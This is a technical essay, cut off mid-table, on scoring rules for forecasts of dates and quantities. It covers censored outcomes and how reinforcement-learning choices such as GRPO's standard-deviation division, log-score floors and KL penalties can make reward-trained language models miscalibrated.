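These results give the penalty for each error, but they don't predict which errors a particular model will make. If a language model's forecasts have about the right width but the wrong centre, the width table hardly matters. When the distribution is symmetric, the log score and the CRPS penalize forecasting too high as much as forecasting too low.

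Analysis also can't show where training will end up. The expected loss is lowest at the truth, but a model takes a limited number of noisy steps towards it, and a rule with the right minimum may still guide those steps poorly. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts one column of a data table from the others. They trained versions of it on a range of scoring rules, then graded every version on all of them. One family of rules raised the distances in the CRPS to a power β, where β = 1 gives the CRPS itself.

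The version trained with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every value of β used for grading, while versions trained at higher values did not consistently lead even when graded at the value they had trained on. The experiments do not isolate the cause, which could be the training budget, the model's capacity or the other settings. Landsgesell and colleagues conclude that the training rule is a setting to tune by experiment, separately from choosing the grading rule.

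## Scoring forecasts of dates when the event may not have happened

Unlike a price, the date of an event may still be unknown when someone grades the forecast, because the event has not happened yet. Suppose a bot forecasts when a regulator will approve a drug, and the grader checks after 12 months. If the regulator has not decided, the grader knows only that the approval date is later than month 12. Statisticians call this censoring, and it is a central problem of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a failure.

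Censored cases can outnumber the rest. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) examines Australian forecasts of when a river would first pass a flood level in the next seven days. The river had not passed the lowest level by the end of the week on more than 81% of 665 occasions.

The CRPS and the log score need modification when an event may never happen. If a forecast gives "never" a 10% chance and the event then happens, the forecast's cumulative probability never rises above 0.9, while the outcome's stays at 1 from the event onward. The CRPS integrates the square of that gap over all later dates, so it is infinite. The log score for a date is computed from a probability density, which is undefined for "never".

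Grading only the questions that have resolved favors forecasts of yes, because a question such as "will the regulator approve this drug within 12 months?" can resolve yes on any day but can usually resolve no only at the deadline. If 100 drugs each have a 5% chance of approval in each of the next 20 months, then after six months about 30 of the questions will have resolved, all of them yes, and a bot that always predicts yes would get a perfect score.

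Forecasts of the date itself have the same problem. Taggart and his co-authors simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products. One forecaster gave the correct distribution given what it knew, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When only those products were scored, the early forecaster had a better (lower) average CRPS than the correct one, 0.237 compared with 0.315. This is another case of the forecaster's dilemma, because the outcome determines which forecasts are scored.

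### Scoring an event that is still pending

The remedy is to keep every question and score only what the grader can know at the cut-off. For a cut-off c and an event time t, the censored log score is

−ln f(t) if the event happened by c, and −ln(1 − F(c)) if it is still pending.

A pending event therefore costs minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast placed after the cut-off. The censored CRPS is the usual integral, stopped at the cut-off:

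∫ (F(x) − 1{t ≤ x})² dx, for x from 0 to c.

Suppose the bot spreads its probability evenly over the next 20 months, with 5% in each. That puts 60% in the first 12 months and 40% after them. A second bot forecasts a later date, with 2% in each of the first 12 months and 76% after them.

| Outcome | Log score, bot | Log score, rival | CRPS to month 12, bot | CRPS to month 12, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
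| Still pending at month 12 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Happened at month 5 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 2.49 | 4.85 |

For the pending drug, the bot's log loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Its CRPS is the integral of (0.05x)² from 0 to 12, which is 1.44 months. The rival does better on both because it forecast a longer wait. But if the bot's distribution is correct, the rival's expected loss exceeds the bot's by 0.29 on the log score and 0.52 months on the CRPS.

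Log loss and CRPS treat near misses differently, as they do for prices. Suppose two forecasts both give a 60% chance of approval by month 12, but one places all of that 60% at month 1 and the other places it all at month 11. If the drug is still pending at month 12, both forecasts have a log loss of 0.92. Their CRPS values are 3.96 and 0.36 months, respectively, because CRPS increases with how long before month 12 the forecast placed the 60%.

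The censored log score also mixes densities with probabilities, because it uses a density for resolved questions and a probability for pending ones. Restating the bot's forecast in years instead of months cuts its loss for approval at month 5 from 3.00 to 0.51, but leaves its loss for a pending drug at 0.92. An average over pending and resolved questions therefore depends on the unit of time and means little by itself.

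Metaculus uses essentially this log score on questions with a bounded range. If the answer falls inside the range, the score uses the forecast's density at the answer, after adding a small uniform density to prevent an infinite loss. If the answer falls beyond the upper or lower bound, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no question about whether the answer would fall beyond that bound. On a drug question whose range ended at month 12, a later approval would be scored only on the 40% probability the bot placed beyond that month.

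Neither score depends on how the forecast spreads probability after the cut-off. The bot could put its remaining 40% on month 13, on the year 2090 or on "never" and get the same score. Both scores can therefore be used for events that never happen, but a good score over two years is no evidence about a five-year forecast.

The cut-off can also change which forecaster scores better. In the product simulation, one forecaster had less information but used it correctly, and another had more but expected failures too late. The second forecaster had the better (lower) CRPS when the cut-off was six months, 0.380 against 0.440, but the worse one when it was twelve, 0.943 against 0.920. Tournament organizers should therefore fix the cut-off before they see any results, and choose one that matches the horizon their users care about.

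### When censored scores stay proper

If the cut-off is fixed in advance, both scores are proper, and any forecast that differs from the true distribution before the cut-off has a higher expected loss than the true distribution. Taggart and his co-authors derive this from a general result on scoring only part of a distribution.

An earlier score, the survival-CRPS, has a slightly different formula and lacks this property. It stops the integral at the cut-off when the event is pending, but runs it to infinity when the event has happened. If the bot moves its last 40% of probability to the final instant before month 12, its loss stays at 1.44 if the drug is still pending. If approval came earlier, its loss falls by 0.43 months, because it is no longer penalized for probability placed after month 12. Claiming that approval within the year is certain therefore never increases the bot's loss.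 Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, constructed a false distribution that scored 1.646 on this rule, against 3.884 for the true one. They also proved that the censored log score is proper, and that score ranked the two distributions correctly.

When cut-offs vary from case to case, scoring requires the extra assumption that the cut-off carries no information about when the event will happen beyond what the forecaster can already see. A grading date set in advance meets this assumption automatically. A platform that withdraws questions once the event looks very unlikely may violate it, because the withdrawn questions are then disproportionately those with late dates. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, note that it is generally impossible to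 tell from the observed data how large the resulting distortion is.

Under that assumption, the censored log score works without any knowledge of how the cut-offs arise. The CRPS needs more if the grader does not know when observation of a resolved case would have ended. Write y for the event time or the cut-off, whichever came first, and G(x) for the probability that observation lasts beyond x. The version that Jonkers and his co-authors derive is

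∫ F(x)² dx over x < y, plus, if the event happened, ∫ (G(x)/G(y)) (1 − F(x))² dx over x > y.

The grader has to estimate G separately from the forecasts. In a forecasting tournament, the grader can usually avoid this by stopping the integral at each question's scheduled end.

Binned forecasts raise another difficulty when the cut-off falls inside a bin. The score has to split that bin's probability between the times before and after the cut-off, and the right split depends on the unknown true distribution. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proves that censored versions of the pinball loss, log score, Brier score and ranked probability score are proper if the weights for this split are correct. Taking the weights from each forecast is risky. When Jonkers and colleagues did this in four simulated settings, the ranked probability score ranked the true distribution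 second in two settings and last of five in another. The binned log score avoids the problem if a bin ends exactly at the cut-off.

Medical researchers often use a weighted Brier score, which counts some observed cases more heavily to make up for those whose observation was cut off early. Rindt and his co-authors show that this score can fail when the cut-off depends on features of the case that the weights ignore. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found that it can also fail when the weights are exactly right. Suppose 40% of events never happen, a quarter of cases have no cut-off, and half the cases are still under observation at the date being scored. By their formula, a forecaster who correctly believes that 60% of events will still be pending at that date gets the best expected score by reporting 50%.

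The bias arises because their average omits cases in which neither an event nor a cut-off is ever recorded. The censored log score can fail for the same reason, although it behaved like a proper score in their simulations. A grader who records every unresolved question as pending on a fixed date keeps those cases, so the result matters little for a forecasting benchmark run this way.

Taggart and his co-authors prove that a grader can still properly score medians, other quantiles and ranges when outcomes are censored, by using the pinball and interval scores and replacing every date past the cut-off with the cut-off. No such score exists for the mean date, because two forecasts can agree on everything up to the cut-off and have different means. Censored data therefore cannot test the "expected" date a bot reports.

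### When a question resolves early

Early resolution causes a separate problem on platforms where forecasters can update their forecasts. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the life of a question, so a forecast that stands for a month counts more than one that stands for a day. If the average stopped when the question resolved, forecasters could exploit it.

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill this year, and a forecaster's score is averaged over the months the question is open. The only vote is at the end of January, and the bill has a 20% chance of passing. If it passes, the question resolves at once and the January forecast makes up the whole average. If it fails, the question stays open through December and the January forecast makes up only a twelfth. The January forecast therefore counts twelve times as much if the bill passes, so a forecaster would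 do best to report 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/12), or 75%, that month.

The table gives the expected scores on Metaculus' Baseline scale, where a perfect forecast earns 100 and a forecast of 50% earns 0. After a failed vote, both forecasters lower their forecasts to 0.1%, the lowest probability allowed.

| January forecast | Average over days before resolution | Average over the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 51 | 76 |
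| 75% | 78 | 68 |

Metaculus uses the whole-year average, with a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. It calls this "score truncation". Each day then works like a separate question whose weight was fixed in advance, so forecasters again get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This incentive depends on dividing by the full scheduled length. Any constant that the forecaster cannot influence would work in place of zero.

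The drawback is that the result looks unfair, since someone who said 99% in January and was right earns 8 points instead of 99. Metaculus' FAQ has an entry for people who wonder why they got a small score when they were right. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016), which introduced averaging over time, already listed the treatment of early resolutions among the things it fixed.

### Point dates, full distributions and deadlines

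The simplest way to grade a date is to ask for a single one and count the days of error. FOReCAst, a benchmark of 2,256 Metaculus questions of which 139 ask for a date, does this with a twist. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, convert an error of d days into

E = 2/(1 + e^(−αd)) − 1,

where α sets how quickly the penalty grows. E is 0 for an exact hit and approaches 1 for a large miss.

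For small errors E is roughly αd/2, so it behaves like absolute error, and the best single date to report is the forecaster's median. The score doesn't depend on spread, so a forecaster who is sure to within a week and one who is unsure to within two years get the same result if their medians match. Forecasters also have to know to report the median. In the product simulation, when everyone reported a mean instead, the forecaster who predicted failures too early scored better on absolute error than the correct one.

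The curve flattens for large errors, so even the median is not always the best date to report. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to day 30, 30% to day 300 and 30% to day 330. The median is day 300. With α at 0.001, reporting day 300 has an expected loss of 0.058, against 0.085 for day 30. With α at 0.1, any miss of several months has a loss of nearly 1, and day 30 becomes the better report, with an expected loss of 0.60 against 0.67 for day 300. The flattening also hides differences between models. Yuan and his co-authors compared 16 older and mostly small models on a shared set of questions, and 14 had an average date error of 1.00 to two decimal places. At that level, the score can barely distinguish a large error from a much larger one.

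FOReCAst grades confidence separately, with a measure it calls CRPS. It computes the model's confidence from the probabilities of the words the model generated, and uses it to set the width of a normal curve around the predicted date. It then compares this curve with another normal curve around the true date, with a width that depends on how well the Metaculus crowd had done. The usual CRPS would compare the forecast with the true date alone.

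Blurring the target rewards a model for overstating its uncertainty. If the crowd's curve always had a standard deviation of 40 days, a model whose honest forecast had a standard deviation of 30 days would score best by stating 50, because the variances add. The benchmark also discards questions whose answers fell outside the Metaculus range, which removes many of the late and pending events that make dates hard.

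Grading a full distribution with a censored score avoids these faults. It rewards the model for reporting its actual uncertainty about dates up to the cut-off, and it keeps events that have not happened yet in the sample. But the model must give a usable distribution, including some probability that the event happens after the cut-off or never.

Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, has the model write a full distribution over dates but grades only one point on it. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with Mantic, the questions take the form "will this event occur before date D?". The model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a distribution over dates, and weights them. Software then reads the probability at D from the cumulative distribution of the weighted mixture. Mantic computes a Brier reward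 from that probability, and training with this reward improved the model's yes/no forecasts.

Asking whether the event will happen by date D handles censoring well, because the answer on D is either yes or no, and an event that never happens counts as no. The loss also cannot exceed 1. Developers still have to wait until D before using a question, because using questions as soon as they resolve would include too many early yeses.

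But the reward depends only on the probability the mixture gives to the event happening by D. The drug forecast that puts 60% at month 1 and the one that puts 60% at month 11 both have a Brier loss of 0.36 if the drug is still pending at month 12, and 0.16 if it was approved at month 5. Training on questions with many different deadlines is of limited help, because the model sees each deadline before it writes the mixture and can learn to get the probability at D right while leaving the rest of the curve in any shape. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the probability at D, but a good record on such questions would not justify relying on the model's median date.

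A developer could close the gap by drawing the deadline at random after the model has output its distribution. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 12 months, the average Brier loss is the CRPS up to month 12, divided by 12. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses random thresholds in this way to train on the CRPS when the exact value is known.

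## How a training procedure can undo a proper score

A proper score guarantees that honest reporting has the best expected score, but a training program has only the scores of a few rollouts on one outcome. It often rescales these scores, caps them or adds other terms before updating the model. Only some of these steps keep the honest report as the best one.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

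Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With only two rollouts, both rewards lie the same distance from their average, and that distance is also their standard deviation. The division therefore turns the advantages into +1 and −1, regardless of how much better one forecast scored than the other. Training then reinforces the forecast that scores better more often, even if it scores much worse the rest of the time.

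Suppose two rollouts forecast the chance that a fair die shows a six, and one gives 5% while the other gives the true 1/6. Five times in six the die shows another number, and the 5% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.025. When a six does come up, the 5% forecast is worse by 0.208. Its average advantage over the pair's mean score is −0.007, so training would slowly discourage it. Dividing by the pair's standard deviation turns each advantage into +1 or −1, and the 5% forecast's average becomes 5/6 − 1/6, or +0.67. Any lower forecast beats any higher one five times in six, so the model's forecasts drift towards zero. The log score gives the same updates here, because it ranks the two forecasts in the same order.

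Forecasts of quantities become too narrow. Suppose the true distribution is a standard normal and both rollouts have the right centre. Under the log score, a forecast half as wide as the truth wins whenever the outcome lands within 0.68 of the centre, which happens 50.3% of the time, although its expected loss is worse by 0.81. A forecast only slightly narrower than the truth wins 68% of the time. Narrowing keeps winning until the stated width is 0.67 of the true one. The other rules have their own stopping points:

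| Rule | Stated width, as a share of the true width | Outcomes inside the stated 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.67 | 73% |
| CRPS | 0.81 | 82% |
| 90% interval score | 0.41 | 50% |

The interval score does worst because a slightly narrower range scores better whenever it still contains the outcome. If the original is a calibrated 90% range, that happens almost 90% of the time.

Larger groups also have this problem. If the rollouts differ only slightly in width, a given outcome gives better scores to either the narrower ones or the wider ones, and the division removes the size of that difference. The stopping points are then the same as for two rollouts. Real rollouts also differ in their centres, which would change the figures.

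Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the effect by training a minimal model on 10,000 simulated yes/no questions. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes, and each question had one randomly drawn outcome. The model output a probability from 1% to 99% for each category and received the log score as its reward. With the division, its probabilities ended up at 1% wherever the true rate was below one half and at 99% wherever it was above. Without the division, the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

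They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on laboratory results to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy hardly differed (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that omit the division, also produced well-calibrated models.

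Their explanation is that the division changes how much each outcome counts. *AlphaBet* extends the argument to questions with several answers. In a large group, the update behaves as though outcome k had a probability proportional to

qₖ / σₖ,

where qₖ is its true probability and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts when k happens. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

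Suppose the rollouts for the die cluster around a probability m. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast changes the reward in proportion to 1 − m if a six comes up and to m if it doesn't, so the reward's standard deviations in the two cases have the ratio 1 − m to m. Training then pushes the model towards the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently states. If it currently states the true odds, 1 to 5, training moves it towards 1 to 25, or 3.8%. From there the target is 1 to 125, or 0.8%. Any smooth, strictly proper rule gives the same ratio, so switching to another such rule does not help.

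With more than two possible answers, the distortion is not always overconfidence. *AlphaBet* proves that the distortion sharpens the forecast if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but in other cases it can flatten the forecast or move probability between answers.

The usual remedy is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. A rollout's own reward makes up 1/K of that average, and the other rewards do not depend on what this rollout said. Its expected advantage is therefore

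(1 − 1/K) × (its expected reward − the model's average expected reward).

The factor is the same for every rollout, so the forecast with the best expected score still has the highest expected advantage. Turtel and colleagues used this version.

*AlphaBet* tested the remedy on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, using questions with several possible answers. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all the answers, so it can reach 2. After 39 training steps with a Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With a log reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Some of the gap under the Brier reward came from badly formatted responses. The run with the division had 121 of these out of 3,188, and the run without it had 3. But the differences in score remained significant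 among valid forecasts, and accuracy again did not differ significantly.

Dropping the division has a drawback for numeric questions scored with the CRPS, because the division also put quantities in different units on the same scale. Dividing instead by something fixed in advance, such as the quantity's past volatility, makes scores comparable across units without changing which forecast has the best expected reward.

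### One outcome per question

A centred reward pushes forecasts in the right direction on average, but a single outcome can push them the wrong way. In the die example, the 5% forecast beats the honest one on most rolls and loses only when a six comes up. The honest forecast's average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 160 rolls under the Brier score, and after about 120 under the log score, because the log score penalizes the 5% forecast more heavily.

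Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure how much this noise hurts training, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for getting close to the right answer. For a second copy, Levy replaced each right answer with a random outcome of 0 or 100, so that an answer of 30 became 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. A third copy was rewarded only for correct formatting. After 512 examples, the copy trained on right answers got about 75% of the problems right and the formatting copy about 67.5%. The copy trained on random outcomes averaged about 65%, so the noisy feedback seemed to reduce accuracy.

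But Levy had used standard GRPO, with the division. That would push an answer of 30 towards zero even with unlimited data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of the division. Levy added a note in October 2026 regretting the choice and saying it weakens the thesis's results on training from outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec also used one random outcome per question, and without the division their models came out calibrated. But their simulation was an easy case, because each category supplied about 500 questions with the same true probability, and news questions rarely repeat like that.

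The scoring rule affects how much each outcome changes the model. When forecasts on a yes/no question are already close to the truth, the log and Brier scores have the same signal-to-noise ratio, but they weight questions differently. Suppose half the rollouts forecast 1%, half forecast 2%, and the event happens. The 2% forecasts get an advantage of 0.35 under the log score and 0.010 under the Brier score. On another question, half forecast 50%, half forecast 60%, and the event happens. The 60% forecasts get an advantage of 0.091 under the log score and 0.045 under the Brier score. The rare surprise counts almost four times as much as the ordinary question under the log score, and about a fifth as much under the Brier score.

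The contrast is larger for quantities, where the outcome can be any distance from the forecast. Suppose two normal forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, with one centred on 0 and the other on 0.1. If the outcome is 1, the second forecast scores better by 0.095 under the log score and 0.066 under the CRPS. If the outcome is 10, the differences are 0.995 and 0.100. Moving a forecast's centre by one unit changes its CRPS by at most one unit. The limit is 20 units for a 90% interval score, but the log score of a normal forecast has no limit, so one wrongly recorded answer can badly distort training.

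If outcomes are normally distributed and the forecasts are nearly right, bounding the effect of outliers means that the CRPS requires about 5% more questions than the log score to estimate the centre equally well, and about 24% more to estimate the width. That seems a small increase in exchange for protection against outliers, at least for a developer who does not care much about the far tails.

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a model that sorts legal documents. The design adds a log loss, which strongly corrects confident mistakes, to a bounded quadratic loss, which keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating.

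They also point out that sampling adds noise of its own. Suppose a model samples answer a with its own probability pₐ and earns cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is half the update from minimising the Brier score directly, with random variation added. If a model outputs its probabilities directly and the developer knows the outcome, there is no reason to accept that variation. A model that reasons in text before it forecasts is harder to train directly, because the score depends on which words it happened to write.

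### Floors and caps

Developers usually limit the log score to keep it from becoming infinite, and how they limit it matters. Turtel and colleagues clip the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, which caps the loss at about 6.9. A model that estimates a probability of 0.05% gets the same score for reporting anything from zero to 0.1%, but it can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its estimate.

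In its log-score runs, *AlphaBet* raises the probability of the answer that came true to 0.001 if it was lower, and leaves the other answer's probability unchanged. This makes the score improper. Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.0005. If the answer is yes, a model that reports zero loses 6.9, the same as a model that reports 0.0005. If the answer is no, the model that reports zero loses nothing and the honest model loses 0.0005, so reporting zero has the lower expected loss. *AlphaBet* gives this counterexample and claims exact properness only for the Brier score and the log score without this floor.

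Reporting zero can also beat honest reporting when the true probability is above the floor. If the true probability is q, reporting zero has an expected loss of 6.9q, while honest reporting has an expected loss of about q(1 − ln q) when q is small. Zero is therefore the better report whenever q is below about 0.27%, which is the floor multiplied by e (2.718). A higher floor widens this range. Levy set a minimum reward of −5, and if a developer applied that limit to log scores on actual outcomes, zero would be the best report for any belief below about 1.8%.

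On a yes/no question the gain from this is tiny, and a model might never learn to exploit it. The gain is larger for a forecast over many bins, because most bins have a small probability even when the tail as a whole does not. Suppose a model forecasts a normally distributed quantity in bins a tenth of a standard deviation wide, and the score treats the probability of the bin containing the outcome as at least 0.001. The model then scores best by putting no probability beyond 2.3 standard deviations from the centre, although 2% of outcomes fall there. The floor has removed the incentive to keep thick tails, which is the log score's main attraction.

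GRPO also clips how far one update can move the model, but this seems not to harm calibration. Bereket and Leskovec ran their simulation with a common limit of 0.2 and a very tight one of 0.001, and calibration was almost the same in both cases.

### Penalties added to the score

Many training programs subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's answers and the starting model's. The best policy under this combined objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

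(the starting model's probability of that answer) × exp(its expected reward / β).

The old beliefs therefore never disappear completely. Suppose the starting model's forecasts for the die are spread around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Under the Brier score, a β of 0.01 leaves the average forecast at about 26%, and a β of 0.001 leaves it at about 19%, still above the true 17%. Under the log score, a β of 0.01 leaves it at about 22%, because the same error reduces the reward more under that rule. So a developer who compares rules at the same β is also comparing penalties of different effective strength.

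Turtel and colleagues dropped the penalty because it trades away some forecast quality to keep the new model close to the old one. A small penalty may not matter much in practice, since Bereket and Leskovec set its weight, β, to 0.001 and their language model was still well calibrated.

Invalid answers need a score, and developers usually give them a fixed one. Turtel and colleagues set the reward at −8 under the log score and −1 under the Brier score, so that no valid forecast does worse. If the penalty is too mild, a model can gain by breaking the format. This is easy to avoid on yes/no questions, because an honest forecast's expected loss is never more than 0.69 under the log score or 0.25 under the Brier score. The CRPS has no such limit, and even an honest forecast of a death count can have an expected CRPS in the hundreds. A fixed penalty of 100 would therefore teach the model to give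 invalid answers to hard questions.

A harsh penalty for invalid answers adds noise to training. Suppose one of eight rollouts is invalid and gets −8, six have log-score rewards of −0.5, and one poor forecast gets −1.2. The group's average is about −1.5, so even the poor forecast has a positive advantage and the update reinforces it. This averages out over many groups, and Turtel and colleagues expected little effect in their experiment because invalid answers were rare. It could matter more early in training, when a model is still learning the format.

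### Scoring samples instead of a stated distribution

Some developers ask the model for a single number and treat the numbers from many rollouts as its predictive distribution. Rewarding each number for its closeness to the outcome, the obvious choice, provides no incentive to keep any spread. The expected reward is highest when every rollout reports the same number, which is the mean of the true distribution if the reward is minus the squared error and the median if it is minus the absolute error. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, set out the proof for squared error and replace that reward with one based on the CRPS of the whole group of rollouts.

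For K samples x₁, …, x_K, the usual formula for the CRPS is

(1/K) Σ |xₖ − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |xₖ − xₗ|,

where the double sum runs over all pairs. The second term gives credit for spread, but not enough of it. The double sum has K² terms, and K of them compare a sample with itself and are always zero. Only K(K − 1) terms compare two separate draws, so the average gap comes out at

(K − 1)/K × E|X − X′|.

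Park and colleagues derive this shortfall and note that it shrinks as K grows.

A simple calculation shows what it does to the best forecast. Write λ for (K − 1)/K, and let F and G be the forecast and true probabilities that the value is at most x. The expected loss at x is

F + G − 2FG − λ(F − F²),

and the value of F that minimises it is ½ + (G − ½)/λ, cut off at 0 and 1. When λ is 1, this is just G, the honest answer. Otherwise F reaches zero while G is still 1/(2K). The best policy is to sample from the true distribution with the outer 1/(2K) removed at each end. With eight samples, the model should never produce a number from the top or bottom 6.25%, and its 90% range would contain 79% of outcomes. With the 12 that Park and colleagues use, the figure would be 82.5%. With two samples it would be 45%.

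The correction is to leave out the comparisons of a sample with itself and divide by the number of real pairs:

fair CRPS = (1/K) Σ |xₖ − y| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σ Σ |xₖ − xₗ|.

Its expected value equals the true CRPS for any K of at least 2, so the model again scores best on average by sampling from its own estimate of the distribution. Weather forecasters developed "fair" scores of this kind for ensembles, the sets of simulation runs that they treat as samples.

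*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that the direction of the error depends on the rule. The uncorrected log score (which meteorologists call the ignorance score) favours ensembles that are too spread out. The paper's corrected log score is fair only for samples from a normal distribution, while the fair CRPS works for any distribution.

The fair version also has a weakness. If all the samples but one equal the outcome exactly, the last one can be anywhere without changing the score, because its error and its credit for spread cancel. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes the "almost fair" CRPS, a weighted average of the fair and ordinary versions. It removes this weakness but adds a small bias towards narrow forecasts.

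A more serious restriction is that the samples must be independent draws from one distribution, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) stresses. Separate rollouts on the same prompt meet this condition, but a list of numbers in a single answer does not, because the model can choose them together. If it lists two numbers and the outcome falls between them, the fair CRPS is zero however far apart they are, so the best answer is a pair of absurd extremes. The ordinary CRPS is the right score for such a list, because the list is itself the stated distribution.

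Even a fair group score still has to become a separate reward for each rollout. Giving every rollout the group's score achieves nothing, since all the advantages are then zero. A natural choice is to reward each sample with minus its own error plus its average distance from the other samples. (The ½ disappears because each pair appears twice in the double sum.)

But centring, which was harmless when forecasts were scored one at a time, now weakens the reward for spread. The distance between two samples appears in both of their rewards, so the group average contains 2/K of a sample's distances but only 1/K of its error. Subtracting this average leaves the spread term with (K − 2)/(K − 1) of its proper weight relative to the error, which is 86% with eight rollouts and zero with two.

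*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes this blindness at two rollouts and finds that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it. In larger groups, the division adds a distortion that rises and falls with group size. For one reward with a bonus for diverse answers, the distortion moved the predicted endpoint of training by up to 0.19 on a probability scale. Models with 9 billion parameters ended training within 0.01 of the predicted endpoints for groups of four and eight.

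A developer can avoid the centring problem by comparing each sample's reward with a baseline calculated as if that sample were absent. Having the model state a whole distribution in every answer also avoids the problem, because the program can then score each rollout on its own.

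## Training experiments on yes/no questions

Experiments on yes/no questions give the cleanest comparisons of scoring rules as rewards, because in the best of them the experimenters changed the reward and kept nearly everything else the same. They also bear on forecasts of quantities. "Will gasoline cost more than $4.10?" asks about one point on a cumulative distribution, and the CRPS is the Brier score added up over all such points. The log score breaks down into yes/no questions too. Suppose a forecaster sorts the possible prices into bins, and hₖ is its probability that the price falls in bin k if it has not fallen in a lower one. When the price does fall in bin k, the log loss is

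−ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₖ₋₁) − ln hₖ,

which is the total log loss on k yes/no questions.

A yes/no forecast is a single probability, so these experiments don't support conclusions about forecasts that need more than one. They can't show, for example, whether a model's forecast of a price would have the right width or thick enough tails. And if the Brier score makes training steadier because it is bounded, the CRPS, which has no upper limit, may not share that advantage.

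### The starting point

Much of this work builds on *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which used the negative Brier score to reward a 14-billion-parameter model. The 10,000 training questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which distorts a proper score. The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. Penalties for such text made it less common.

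After training on a further 100,000 generated questions, the version without the division had a Brier score of 0.192 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market's prices scored 0.151. Training also cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.089 to 0.054. The paper compared several training algorithms but used only one scoring rule for all its reinforcement learning.

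*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such questions in bulk. The model gets only information from before a cut-off date, and the answer comes from later information. Training on these questions improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, by 27% and halved its calibration error.

### Five rules on the same questions

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues used the same procedure to compare five rewards. They built 8,041 questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. They trained on 7,076 of these and held back the other 965 for testing. All five runs started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and used the same data, settings, and numbers of steps and rollouts.

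The five rules are all strictly proper, and differ in which probabilities they treat as most important to get right. If p is the stated probability, each rule's loss is, up to a constant,

∫ (1 − q) w(q) dq for q from p to 1 if the answer is yes, and ∫ q w(q) dq for q from 0 to p if it is no,

where w(q) is the weight on errors around the probability q.

- The Brier score has the same weight everywhere.
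- The log score's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.
- The spherical score, stated as a reward, is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Its weight at 50% is about 2.8 times its weight at 0 or 1.
- Beta(2,8) concentrates on low probabilities, and its weight peaks at 12.5%.
- Beta(8,8) concentrates on the middle. Its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%.

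Each model then made five separate forecasts for every held-out question. In the table, calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, averaged over ten bins. Ranking is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that did not, so higher is better.

| Reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Tokens per answer |
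|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
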